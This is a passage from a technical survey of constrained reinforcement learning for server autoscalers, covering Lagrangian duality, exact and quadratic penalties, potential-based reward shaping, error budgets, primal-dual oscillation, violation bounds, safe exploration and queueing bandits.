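The standard theory of constrained problems shows why mixing matters. Let R(π) be the average reward of a policy π, C(π) its average violation rate and d the limit. The *Lagrangian* combines them:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(C(\pi) - d\big)$$

For a fixed λ, λd is the same for every policy, so maximising the Lagrangian is equivalent to maximising the reward with a fixed penalty. Let D(λ) be the highest value of the Lagrangian over all policies. A policy that meets the limit has C(π) ≤ d, so for every λ ≥ 0 its Lagrangian is at least as large as its reward. D(λ) is therefore an upper bound on the reward that any policy can earn within the limit. The *dual problem* is to find the λ that makes this bound as low as possible. The *duality gap* is the amount by which the lowest bound exceeds the best reward achievable within the limit.

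In the example with two, four or five replicas, the bound reaches its minimum of −0.028 per step at λ ≈ 0.79. A controller restricted to one replica count can earn at best −0.04 within the limit, by running four replicas, so the gap between this and the bound is 0.012. A controller that can mix replica counts earns −0.028 by running 2.8 replicas on average, which reduces the gap to zero.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that the gap is zero for CMDPs with a general class of policies, although these problems are not convex. For policies with a limited number of parameters, such as neural networks, the result holds approximately if they are flexible enough. This is useful because the dual problem is convex and has only one unknown per limit, which makes searching for the best λ far easier than searching over policies.

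However, a zero gap means only that two numbers are equal, which does not tell an operator which policy to run. At λ ≈ 0.79, always running two replicas, always running five and every mixture of the two score the same, so the penalised reward does not favour the mixture that runs five 26% of the time. A learner trained with exactly the right weight may settle on two replicas and breach the SLO in 4% of steps. The 2019 paper cautions that its theorems do not make every constrained problem solvable.

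The gap can also be positive when the operator is unsure how the system behaves and wants the limit to hold in the worst case. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small example where one transition probability lies between a lower and an upper bound. The gap is zero if the bounds are equal, but can be positive otherwise. An autoscaler that has to meet its limit for every server failure rate in some range has this kind of problem, so even the value at the best λ may be wrong.

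### The monitoring example

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) argue in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that ties like the one at λ ≈ 0.79 are widespread. An ordinary decision problem, including one with a fixed penalty, always has an optimal policy that never randomises, but constrained problems often need randomisation. When the gap is zero, the best constrained policy is also optimal for the penalised problem at the right λ. If that policy randomises, it must therefore tie with one that doesn't.

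Their example has three states, R₀, R₁ and R₂. From R₀ the learner must move to R₁ or R₂, and from either of those it can stay or go back to R₀. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of R₁ and R₂, and otherwise as much time as possible in R₀. In a datacentre, R₁ and R₂ could be two customers who are each entitled to a third of a machine, and R₀ could be background work. The solution is to toss a fair coin at every step, which leads to exactly a third of the time in each state.

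The penalised version pays 1 point per step in R₀, λ₁ in R₁ and λ₂ in R₂, apart from a constant. There are only a few cases:

- If both weights are below 1, the best policy returns to R₀ as often as it can, which is half the time. The two customers share the other half, so at least one of them gets less than a third.
- If λ₁ is above 1 and larger than λ₂, the best policy stays in R₁ forever. If λ₂ is the larger one, it stays in R₂.
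- If both weights equal 1, every state pays the same and every policy is optimal, including the coin toss and including policies that never visit R₂.

The right weights are λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, and they provide no information about what to do.

To remedy this, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose making the weights part of the state. In training, the learner sees many values of λ₁ and λ₂ along with its position, and learns the best response to each. In operation, a separate rule starts the weights at zero and adjusts them after every fixed number of steps, for as long as the policy runs. It raises λ₁ if the share of time in R₁ during those steps was below a third, and lowers it if the share was above a third. It adjusts λ₂ in the same way.

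In Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' run of the three-state example, the policy in R₁ switches between always leaving and always staying. Neither behaviour meets the requirements, but over the whole run the share of time in R₁ is a third. As long as a state's weight never hits its floor of zero, it is proportional to the total shortfall so far, so it tracks how much time the learner still has to make up in that state. They also tested the method on a larger problem, which required the learner to spend 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. All 100 runs, each 200,000 steps long, met all four requirements.

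They prove that the long-run averages meet the limits with probability one, and that the reward comes within a small margin of the best possible. The proof assumes that some policy meets every limit with room to spare, that rewards are bounded, and that each measuring period gives an unbiased estimate of the policy's average. The weights have to keep moving after deployment, since an operator who freezes them gets one of the policies that fail. The guarantee also puts no bound on how long the system can stay on the wrong side of a limit before the weights catch up. (Adjusting weights during training raises further problems, which belong with the theory of violations while the system learns.)

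### Penalties on the excess

Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, object to guarantees that hold only on average over the policies produced during training. Slack in one policy can offset violations by another, and averaging the parameters of several neural networks does not generally give a usable policy. They use a different kind of penalty to obtain a guarantee for the last policy, which is the one an operator would deploy.

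The penalties so far charge for every breach, including those that the limit allows. The alternative is to charge only for the excess, the amount by which a policy's average violation rate is over the limit. The simplest version is a hinge:

$$\text{cost} = 0.01\,n + \kappa \max\big(0,\ C(\pi) - d\big)$$

Here n is the average number of replicas. In the example with two, four or five replicas, any κ above 0.79 makes the mixture that averages 2.8 replicas the single best policy. A weight of 10 selects the same mixture as a weight of 1, because going further below the limit brings no extra reward. With a penalty of 10 for each breach instead, the best policy would be to always run five replicas.

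A penalty is *exact* if a finite weight gives the same solution as the constrained problem. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that the hinge is exact for the problem its algorithm solves at each policy update, provided κ is at least the largest Lagrange multiplier at the constrained optimum. The proof requires that the constrained optimum also optimize the Lagrangian, so it does not cover problems with a duality gap. A weight strictly above the multiplier is safer, because at exactly 0.79 in the replica example, always running two replicas still ties with the best mixture.

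The hinge works because it has a kink at the limit. Its slope is zero just below the limit and κ just above it, so the penalty for even a tiny excess outweighs the benefit.

A quadratic penalty, β·max(0, C(π) − d)², has no kink at the limit. Its slope is close to zero just above the limit, so a small excess is barely penalized. In the replica example, allowing one more percentage point of breaches gains about 0.0079 points per step. The best policy under the quadratic penalty therefore exceeds the limit by 0.79/(2β), where the added penalty from any further excess equals the added gain. The breach rate is 3.1% with β = 395 and 3.01% with β = 3,950, and no finite β brings it to exactly 3%.

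Wolf and colleagues prove a similar relation for a harder class of problems. To keep the expected excess below ε, they need a weight that grows in proportion to 1/ε. Larger weights also slow training. In a grid-world test where the learner had to visit as many different states as possible within a safety limit, training took about 3,500 rounds with β = 0.1 and 10,000 with β = 100. The final policies were about equally good once β was large enough to enforce the limit, so overestimating β mainly lengthened training. Wolf and colleagues chose the quadratic form because its smoothness makes their proof possible, but they prefer the hinge for problems that are not smooth themselves.

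In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) combine an ordinary Lagrange multiplier with a quadratic penalty on the excess over the limit. The multiplier provides the slope at the limit that the quadratic term lacks, so the weight on the quadratic term can stay finite. The quadratic term is zero when the policy is within the limit, and they prove that adding it leaves the candidate solutions of the constrained problem unchanged.

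An engineer cannot simply write an exact penalty into the reward for a single step, because C(π) is an average over everything the policy does, and one slow minute does not show whether that average is above 3%. The training algorithm has to estimate C(π) from many steps and add the penalty to its objective. Penalizing each violation is much easier to implement, which is probably one reason most of the published reward functions for servers do it.

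### The argument over fixed penalties

Ramirez and colleagues argue that engineers should not use fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements, except for penalties on the amount by which a limit is exceeded. They write about deep learning in general, so some of their arguments apply to controllers more strongly than others.

One argument, based on the cosine example, is that for some problems no penalty weight gives the right solution. This matters less in reinforcement learning, where policies can mix and the right weight at least gives the right value. But the learner can still end up with the wrong policy, as the monitoring example shows.

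Another argument against fixed penalty weights is that finding a suitable one can take many training runs. A weight's effect depends on the units of the reward and of every other term, so a value that works for one system may fail for the next, and each attempt takes a full training run. In one example from Ramirez and colleagues, an engineer wants a neural network that does without half of its parameters and needs seven runs to find a suitable weight by repeated bisection. In another, a classifier's average predicted probability for one class has to reach 70%. None of 20 fixed weights spread over six orders of magnitude hit the target, but 15 of the same 20 values did when used as step sizes for an adjustable multiplier. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search between 1 and 2.15 might have found a fixed weight that works.

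They also argue that fixed penalties weaken accountability, which may matter most to an operator. In the first replica example, lowering λ from 2 to 1 raises the breach rate from 0.8% to 1.5%. In a list of code changes, this looks like routine tuning. Raising a stated limit from 1% to 1.5% has a similar effect on users, but everyone can see what has changed.

There is also a good case for keeping fixed penalties, and Ramirez and colleagues discuss much of it themselves. A fixed penalty needs no changes to the learning algorithm and no multiplier to tune. Constrained methods can oscillate or fail to converge, and the usual fixes add more settings. A policy that meets a limit in training may also break it on new data, although this is equally true of a policy trained with a penalty. If demand exceeds what all the available servers can handle, the constrained problem has no solution. An adjustable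 multiplier then tends to keep growing, which is at least a useful warning that the limits can't be met.

Most importantly, many goals are trade-offs, which suit a penalty better than a hard limit. Operators would like their autoscaler not to add and remove servers constantly, for example, but few could name the maximum acceptable number of changes per hour. A penalty also works better when violations cost money, as in the refund contracts that Handaoui and colleagues used. If the refund is the only harm, a hard limit would force the provider to waste money by spending more on preventing violations than it saves in refunds.

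An SLO, by contrast, already has an agreed number, and a fixed penalty replaces it with a weight that somebody has to guess.

### Shaping terms that leave the best policy unchanged

Engineers also add terms to the reward just to speed up learning, a practice known as *reward shaping*. These terms can teach the wrong behaviour. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) recounts a 1998 experiment in which a learner had to ride a bicycle to a goal. It was rewarded for riding towards the goal but not penalised for riding away from it, so it rode in circles around its starting point. Similarly, an autoscaler that earned a bonus whenever a queue got shorter, with no penalty when the queue got longer, could learn to let queues build up so that it could clear them.

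Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this problem. The designer chooses a *potential* Φ, a function that gives each state a number, and adds

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for every move from a state s to a state s′. The theorem is that any policy that is optimal with these terms is also optimal without them, and vice versa. Klassen gives a proof for the best policy's long-run values, but adding up the terms over time makes the reason clear:

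$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big) + \gamma^2\big(\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big) + \dots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

If Φ is bounded and γ is below 1, the terms cancel except for the potential of the starting state. They add the same total to the return of every policy that starts there, so they cannot change which policy is best. Klassen notes that they also leave the ranking of all other policies unchanged.

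The designer could set Φ for the queue to −0.01 times the number of waiting requests. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the queue grows from 0 to 100 in one step and drops back to 0 in the next. The first step adds 0.99 × (−1) − 0 = −0.99. The second adds 0 − (−1) = 1, which is 0.99 after discounting. The total is zero, so the agent gains nothing by letting the queue grow and then clearing it.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves a converse. Apart from rescaling the whole reward or shifting it by a constant, any other change may make a worse policy optimal, and the designer can rule this out only by knowing more about the system.

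Potential-based terms still affect how a learner explores. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner that receives these terms makes the same updates as a learner without them that starts with Φ added to its initial estimates. Giving long queues a low potential is therefore like starting the learner with low estimates for long queues. This may reduce the number of bad trials, but the learner can still revise those estimates with experience.

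A penalty for SLO violations is not generally potential-based. Suppose the service leaves a healthy state, spends ten steps in violation and returns to the same healthy state. Without discounting, potential-based terms add up to zero over this loop, while a penalty of λ per step in violation adds up to −10λ. The total depends on what the policy does, so the penalty can change which policy is best.

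The penalty is meant to change the best policy. If the reward contained only the cost of servers, the best policy would be to run as few as possible, and a penalty that left that policy unchanged would be useless. But because the penalty changes the best policy, no theorem rules out reward distortion, where the new reward favours behaviour that nobody wanted. One example is an autoscaler that abandons an overloaded service because each extra server only adds to its costs.

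The theorem is most useful for deciding which extra terms are safe to add. Shaikh and colleagues considered a penalty for running more or fewer replicas than a traffic forecast indicated. They left it out because it was not potential-based and would have punished the spare capacity that a service needs while demand is rising. Instead, they gave the controller the forecast as an input. The trained controller still followed the forecast more closely than did KEDA, a widely used autoscaler that reacts to events such as incoming requests. They point out that any controller that makes smooth changes would do well on this measure, so the result is weak evidence that the penalty was unnecessary, though their argument for leaving it out does not depend on it.

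### Error budgets as part of the state

A policy that manages a monthly error budget needs to observe both the remaining budget and the date. A budget of 1% of minutes allows 432 minutes of violation in a 30-day month. Suppose it is the 29th, and traffic, latency and the number of servers are all normal. If the service has used only 10 minutes of its budget, the controller can safely run fewer servers. If it has used 431, the controller should run extra ones. A policy that observes only traffic, latency and servers has to do the same thing in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. The date matters because 100 remaining minutes are plenty on the 29th but very few on the 2nd.

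An ordinary CMDP limits only the expected number of violations, so an optimal policy needs no record of past ones, but a single month can go far over the budget. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, point out that an optimal policy may combine rare catastrophes with excessive caution the rest of the time. In their simulated driving task, a learner trained with a limit on the average cost stayed just under its budget on average, but individual runs often exceeded it, sometimes by more than a factor of two. When they penalised only the cost above the budget in each run, the average excess was close to zero and the reward was slightly lower.

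Limits on what actually happens in each month require the running total in the state. Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, add the cost so far to what the learner observes. Let R be the reward for the month, M the minutes of violation and B the budget. The month's score is then

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} R & \text{if } M \le B \\ R - \lambda M & \text{if } M > B \end{cases}$$

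The learner receives no penalty while it is within the budget. In the step that exceeds the budget, it receives a penalty for all the minutes so far, and after that for each further minute.

With this score, a finite weight can limit how often the service exceeds its budget. Let Ψ be the highest expected reward when the operator ignores the budget, and Ψ₀ the highest for a policy that never exceeds it. The best policy under the new score must score at least Ψ₀, because a policy that never exceeds the budget can achieve that score. The best policy's expected reward is at most Ψ, so its expected penalty is at most Ψ − Ψ₀. Every month over budget incurs a penalty of more than λB, so the chance of exceeding the budget is at most (Ψ − Ψ₀)/(λB). If ignoring the budget would raise the expected reward by 1,000 points a month, a weight of about 46 points per minute keeps the chance below 5% for a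 budget of 432 minutes.

Jiang and colleagues prove a similar bound for the expected cost. Both results assume that some policy never goes over the budget, which is doubtful for a service whose traffic can exceed the capacity of all its servers. The operator would also have to estimate Ψ − Ψ₀, although an overestimate only makes the policy more cautious.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires also keep a running total in the state, and start it from a value that represents the budget. Because the learner trains with many starting values, the operator can change the budget later without retraining. This would suit a service whose SLO differs between customers or changes from year to year.

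If the state includes a monthly budget, an operator should expect violations to cluster at the end of the month. Unused minutes are worth nothing once the month is over, so a controller with 300 minutes left on the last day has an incentive to use up those minutes by cutting servers. This stays within the budget, but users on that day get most of the month's violations. Preventing it takes an additional limit over a shorter period, such as a day, with its own running total.

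## Theory: violations that occur while the system learns

A penalty comes too late to prevent a learner's first violation. Suppose an autoscaler runs three replicas and has never tried two. Two replicas might be enough, or they might breach the SLO constantly, but the service looks the same in both cases while three or more are running. A controller without prior knowledge therefore has the same data in both cases and has to act the same way. If it tries two replicas, it breaches the SLO in the second case, and if it never tries them, it pays for an unnecessary replica in the first. Raising the penalty weight from 1 to 1,000 does not affect that first trial, because the controller has not yet received a penalty.

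To avoid its first violation, the system needs information from a source other than violations, such as a simulator or a policy that engineers already know to be safe. Sometimes it can use a warning sign in its measurements, such as latency rising steadily before it crosses the target.

### Adjusting the weight during training

A Lagrange multiplier is a penalty weight that the training algorithm raises while the service exceeds its limit and lowers while there is room to spare. After each round of training, the algorithm measures the violation rate C and compares it with the limit d:

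$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(C - d)\big)$$

The step size η sets how fast the weight moves. Methods that alternate this update with improvements to the policy are called *primal-dual* methods.

The first replica example from the previous section shows what the rule does. In that example, the limit is 1% and four replicas are the fewest that meet it. Suppose η is 10, λ starts at 0, and in every round the controller finds the best number of replicas for the current λ and measures the breach rate exactly.

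| Round | λ at the start | Replicas | Breach rate | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 0 to 0.60 | 2 | 3% | +0.20 per round |
| 5 to 17 | 0.80 to 1.40 | 3 | 1.5% | +0.05 per round |
| 18 and 19 | 1.45, 1.43 | 4 | 0.8% | −0.02 per round |
| 20 | 1.41 | 3 | 1.5% | +0.05 |
| 21 and 22 | 1.46, 1.44 | 4 | 0.8% | −0.02 per round |

The service exceeds its limit for the first 17 rounds. From round 20 on, the controller repeats a cycle of seven rounds with 3, 4, 4, 3, 4, 4 and 4 replicas. The average breach rate over a cycle is exactly 1%, but the two rounds with three replicas have a rate of 1.5%. The number of replicas never settles because the controller uses three when λ is below about 1.43 and four when it is above.

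With η = 1, the initial violation lasts 184 rounds instead of 17. With η = 100, it lasts one round, after which the controller again breaks the limit in two rounds out of seven. With η = 1,000, the controller overreacts and cycles through 2, 5, 5, 5 and 4 replicas. The average breach rate is still 1%, but one round in five has a rate of 3%, and the controller runs 4.2 replicas on average, which costs more than running four all the time. In practice, a large step also makes λ react to measurement noise, which this example leaves out.

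An operator could skip the first 17 rounds by starting λ at 1.45, but choosing that value requires the same knowledge of breach rates as choosing a good fixed penalty.

*Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019) describes the same weakness in general terms. The Lagrangian method may end with a safe policy, but it does not guarantee that the policies it produces during training are safe, because an unsafe policy may score best under the current value of λ.

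Violations can continue after training ends. Guarantees for primal-dual methods usually apply to a *mixture policy*, which stores the policies from every round and picks one at random for deployment. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that such a mixture takes a lot of memory and meets the limit only on average over the random pick. In the replica example, an operator who deployed the policy from a random round of the seven-round cycle would have a 2 in 7 chance of running three replicas permanently, with a breach rate of 1.5%.

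Their remedy adds an entropy bonus to the objective and, at each update, pulls λ slightly towards zero. The bonus alone stops the oscillation in the replica example. With a bonus of 0.001 times the entropy, the best policy is random, and its probabilities shift gradually as λ changes. The multiplier then settles at about 1.55, where the controller runs three replicas 29% of the time, four 69% and five 2%. This single policy has an expected breach rate of 1%.

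Lu and colleagues prove that, given a good starting policy, the last policy comes within ε of both the best reward and the limit after a number of updates that grows roughly as 1/ε^3.5. Halving ε therefore makes the bound on updates about 11 times larger. The result applies only to the final policy and does not bound the violations that occur before it.

### Regret and cumulative violation

To bound the harm done during training, theorists add up the violations over all K episodes. They also add up the regret, the reward lost to learning. Let Cₖ be the expected violation rate of the policy in episode k. There are two ways to add up the excess over the limit d:

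$$\text{weak} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_{k=1}^{K} (C_k - d)\Big) \qquad\qquad \text{strong} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max(0,\ C_k - d)$$

In the weak sum, an episode below the limit cancels an episode above it. In the strong sum nothing cancels. (Some papers call the two sums soft and hard violation.)

In the replica example, treating each round as an episode, the weak sum reaches 14.5 percentage points after 17 rounds and stays between 14.1 and 14.7 from then on. The strong sum keeps growing by one point every seven rounds and reaches 155 points after 1,000 rounds. Judged by the weak sum alone, the controller would appear to have stopped doing harm in round 17. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* that even when the weak violation is zero, the strong violation can grow in proportion to the number of episodes.

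Many algorithms have bounds proportional to √K on both regret and weak violation, where K is the number of episodes. The totals can keep growing, but the average per episode shrinks because quadrupling the number of episodes only doubles the bound. Zuo and He's result is of this type, although their algorithm must also estimate the constraint limit from noisy samples.

A strong bound restricts individual episodes more than a weak one does. Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, point out that if the strong violation over K episodes is at most √K, then at most √K/ε episodes can exceed the limit by ε or more. In a million episodes, ignoring constants, at most 10,000 (1%) could exceed it by 0.1 or more. A weak bound would allow a controller to exceed the limit by 0.1 in half of all episodes,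 provided it stayed 0.1 below in the other half.

Their own algorithm achieves a strong bound of order √K, but the operator has to supply a policy that meets the limit by some margin. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) gave the first primal-dual algorithm for an unknown system whose strong sums provably grow more slowly than the number of episodes. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) includes a comparison which reports that this algorithm does not need a known safe policy, but that its bound grows as T^0.93, where T is the number of episodes. For a million episodes that is about 380,000, compared with 1,000 for √T. The average violation still goes to zero under such a bound, but extremely slowly.

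Zuo and colleagues keep the total strong violation nearly constant, assuming only that some strictly safe policy exists. Their algorithm tightens the limit by a safety margin that shrinks as data accumulates, and it uses an entropy bonus and regularization of λ to prevent oscillation. But the margin shrinks only as 1/T^(1/6), so making it ten times smaller takes a million times as many episodes. As a result, the regret bound grows as T^(5/6).

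The experiments ran the algorithm on small random problems with 20 states, five actions and five steps per episode. It kept violations near zero in each episode, while an ordinary primal-dual method oscillated and its strong violation kept growing. However, the experiments multiplied the theoretical margin by 10⁻⁵ because the full margin was too cautious to be useful. The results therefore support the general design more than the theorem, whose guarantee depends on the full margin.

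### The cost of random actions

Some bounds leave out the exploratory actions. Zhou and colleagues study systems with continuous measurements, where the algorithm must also learn which features of the state matter. They distinguish the policy the algorithm recommends in each round from the policy it executes, which mixes in random actions to collect data.

In round k, the algorithm explores with probability 1/kᵖ. A larger p means fewer random actions but slower learning. Over K rounds, exploration adds violations of order K^(1−p), and the recommended policies add violations of order K^(1/2+p). At p = 1/4, both are of order K^(3/4). For 10,000 rounds, this bound is 1,000, ignoring constants. If the algorithm explored at a constant rate and the bound counted only the recommended policies, the bound would be 100.

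Even the larger figure omits some steps that users of a live service would experience. The algorithm may have to run the system for many steps to reach a state before sampling it, and the bounds do not count all of those steps.

### Learning with a known safe policy

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proves that an algorithm can learn without any violations, with a probability as close to 1 as the operator likes. The algorithm needs to start from a *strictly safe* policy, one whose expected cost is below the limit by some margin.

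The algorithm runs the safe policy until it has enough data to be confident that this policy's cost is below the midpoint between the true cost and the limit. It then considers every policy that meets the limit under a pessimistic estimate of cost, and runs the one with the highest reward under an optimistic estimate. The optimistic reward estimate encourages exploration, which the pessimistic cost estimate keeps within the limit.

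"No violations" here means that every policy's expected breach rate stays within the limit, so the learner can use the unused part of the error budget to experiment. Suppose five replicas are known to breach the SLO in 0.4% of steps and the limit is 1%. If trying fewer replicas can cause at most one breached step, the controller can do so in about 0.6% of steps and still meet the limit. At 15 seconds a step, that is one or two trials an hour. If one bad trial could instead cause breaches for the rest of an hour-long episode, the controller can run a trial in only 0.6% of hours, or about once a week.

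The theoretical bound on how long the algorithm must run only the safe policy is even more pessimistic. It grows with the fourth power of the episode length and the cube of the number of states. For 240 steps, ten states, five actions and the limits above, the bound is about 11 trillion episodes, even without its constants and logarithms. The actual wait would probably be far shorter, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

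If the operator knows that a strictly safe policy exists and knows its cost, but not the policy itself, Liu and colleagues can guarantee only a bounded total violation. Their second algorithm uses a multiplier and a shrinking safety margin, and it breaks the limit in early episodes. It is optimistic about costs as well as rewards, so an untried action looks safer than the data suggest, and only the margin counteracts this. The bound applies to the weak sum, so a controller could satisfy it while alternating between good and bad episodes forever, as in the replica example.

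Like the result of Zuo and He, both results assume finitely many states and actions and episodes of fixed length. They also assume that the initial state distribution and transition probabilities are the same in every episode, and that the noise in the measured rewards and costs is independent. A web service violates most of these assumptions. Traffic grows and software updates change how much each server can handle, so a policy that was strictly safe may become unsafe within a few months.

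Chow and colleagues propose a method for neural networks that also starts from a policy within the limit. It calculates how far this policy's violations fall below the limit, and restricts each update so that the new policy can add no more than that difference. If the network's estimates were exact, every policy during training would stay within the limit. Because they are not, the method includes a backup rule that reduces violations, and it guarantees only that each policy nearly meets the limit.

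### Overload outlasts its cause

Most of these bounds assume that the system resets between episodes, but an overloaded service still has unserved requests waiting when the next episode begins.

Suppose a service can handle 100 requests a second, and an exploratory action cuts this to 50 for ten seconds. At 90 arrivals a second, the queue grows by 40 requests a second and reaches 400. Once capacity recovers, the queue shrinks by only ten a second, so it takes another 40 seconds to clear. At 60 arrivals a second, the queue reaches 100 and clears in 2.5 seconds. Requests wait a total of 10,000 seconds in the busy case and 625 in the quiet one, so the same action causes 16 times as much waiting when the service is busy.

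The delay also makes the mistake harder to learn from. If every second with a backlog incurs a penalty, the controller in the busy case receives 40 of its 50 penalties after it has corrected the mistake.

Pavse, Zurek and colleagues (2024) found in *Learning to Stabilize Online Reinforcement Learning in Unbounded State Spaces* that neural network controllers can let queues grow out of control even when the reward penalizes every waiting job. In their simplest example, a server has to choose which of two queues to serve. Serving an empty queue while jobs wait in the other is always a mistake, but chance often hides it. The queues may stay the same length after the mistake, yet grow after a correct choice if the service attempt fails and another job arrives. As the queues grow, the network also has to handle lengths far outside its training experience, such as 10,000 jobs after training mostly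 on queues of ten.

They add a second penalty for any increase in backlog, measured by the total number of waiting jobs or the sum of the squared queue lengths. At the start of training, this raised the estimated disadvantage of serving an empty queue from 0.09 to 0.25 on a normalised scale. The added penalty is a form of potential-based shaping, and they prove that it leaves the best policy unchanged in their setting. It helps the learner detect mistakes sooner, but the learner still starts with random actions and has to make some mistakes first.

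Another option is to stop exploring when queues get too long. In Liu, Xie and Modiano's *RL-QN* (2020), the controller explores and learns only while queues are below a threshold. Above it, the controller switches to a fallback policy known to keep the system stable. As the threshold rises, the gap between the trained system's average backlog and the best possible shrinks almost exponentially, but exploration can also build up longer queues before the fallback takes over.

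### Exploring when the queue is empty

The harm from a mistake depends on the backlog, so it makes sense to explore when the queue is empty. *Queueing bandits* are a simple model of this. A controller has one queue and several servers (or communication channels), and in each time slot it picks one server, which completes a job with some unknown probability. The *queue length regret* is the expected extra backlog, summed over time, compared with always using the best server.

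Testing a slow server while the queue is empty delays nobody. In *Learning Algorithms for Minimizing Queue Length Regret*, Stahlbuhk, Shrader and Modiano (2020) prove that for any algorithm whose choices don't depend on the queue, there are service rates at which regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of time. An algorithm that favours exploration while the queue is empty can keep total regret below a constant however long it runs, provided at least one server is faster than the arrival rate.

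The algorithm also has to explore when the queue is busy, at least enough to escape from a server that cannot keep up. Suppose a job arrives in half of all slots and the controller has settled on a server that succeeds in 30% of them. The backlog grows by 0.2 jobs per slot, or 2,000 jobs in 10,000 slots. The queue almost never empties again, so a controller that explored only when the queue was empty would not find another server that succeeds in 70% of slots.

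*Learning Unknown Service Rates in Queues* (2016) describes two stages of learning. Early on, the extra backlog caused by learning grows much as the losses of an ordinary bandit algorithm do. Once the algorithm is good enough to keep the queue stable, the queue empties repeatedly, and each time the extra backlog from past mistakes returns to zero. The expected extra backlog then falls over time.

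Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Parameter-Free Best-of-Both-Worlds Policy for Queueing Bandits*, present an algorithm that also copes with arrivals and service rates that change arbitrarily. It works in three phases:

- While the queue is empty and no work is arriving, it tests channels at random.
- When work arrives, it uses the channel that did best in those tests.
- If the busy period lasts too long or the backlog grows too large, it switches to a more robust bandit algorithm until the queue is empty.

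To decide whether the backlog is too large, it compares the real queue with an imaginary one that receives the same arrivals and perfect service in every round. The difference is the backlog caused by imperfect service, so a burst of traffic alone does not trigger the switch.

If arrivals and services follow fixed probabilities, total regret stays below a constant. The proof requires that some rounds have no arrivals and that a single best channel serves faster than the arrival rate. If conditions change arbitrarily, the backlog at any moment exceeds the backlog from using any single channel by at most about √(KL), where K is the number of channels and L is the length of the longest busy period. The previous bound grew as T^(3/4), where T is the total running time, so the improvement is largest when the queue empties often.

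Lee and Kim ran 1,000 simulations of 10,000 rounds each. With fixed probabilities, their algorithm had substantially lower regret than three earlier ones, although two of those had shorter queues by the end. With changing probabilities, it did about as well as two of the three, one of which did slightly better. The constant in the theorem is much less encouraging than the simulations, because its largest term is about 800 million, before constant factors, for the fixed probabilities they tested.

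A more basic obstacle to using these algorithms on a web service is their assumption that a server's speed does not depend on the backlog, so that a test in a quiet moment shows how the server will perform in a busy one. This may be roughly true when a router compares two machines of different speeds. It fails for an autoscaler that needs to know whether three replicas can handle peak traffic, because a test under light nighttime traffic can't show that. A large service also rarely has an empty queue, so its operator would have to explore when load is low instead, when mistakes do less harm, though still some.

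### Virtual queues

The multiplier update has the same form as the equation for a queue. A real queue grows by the number of arrivals, shrinks by the number of completed requests and cannot fall below zero. Network engineers use the same equation to enforce limits on other quantities, such as average power use, by keeping a *virtual queue* Q:

$$Q \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ Q + C - d\big)$$

In a virtual queue, violations are the arrivals and the limit is the service rate. The queue's length is the total excess over the limit that the system has not yet made up for.

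In the *drift-plus-penalty* method, the controller chooses the action that minimises V × cost + Q × violations, where V is a fixed number. Dividing by V gives cost + (Q/V) × violations, so Q/V acts as the penalty weight and 1/V as the step size η. In the replica example, the controller makes the same choices with V = 0.1 as it does using the multiplier with η = 10.

This view gives a simple proof that the average meets the limit. If the virtual queue starts empty, the total excess over t rounds is at most the queue's length, Q. The average excess is therefore at most Q/t, which goes to zero as long as the queue grows more slowly than t. After 1,000 rounds of the replica example, the queue's length is 14.6 percentage points, so the average breach rate is about 1.015%.

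A larger V brings the average cost closer to the best possible, within a gap proportional to 1/V, but lets the virtual queue grow in proportion to V. The controller lowers cost by allowing more total violation before it reacts. The method does not need the probabilities of future traffic, but it assumes that the controller can accurately predict what each action will do in the current step. An autoscaler that has never run two replicas cannot make that prediction, and its virtual queue is still empty when it first runs them.

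## Benchmark experiments: fixed penalties against adjusted ones

Theory gives reasons to adjust a penalty weight during training, but most of its guarantees cover small problems or idealised algorithms. Researchers use benchmarks to see how the methods behave with neural networks, training several algorithms on the same task under the same limit. Most of these tasks involve simulated robots, though one recent comparison uses a communication network.

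Much of this work builds on Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks that Ray, Achiam and Amodei released in 2019. A robot earns reward for reaching goals and incurs a separate cost for entering hazardous areas. Belouadah and colleagues cite the 2019 experiments as evidence that simple methods can match or beat more complex ones such as constrained policy optimisation (CPO).

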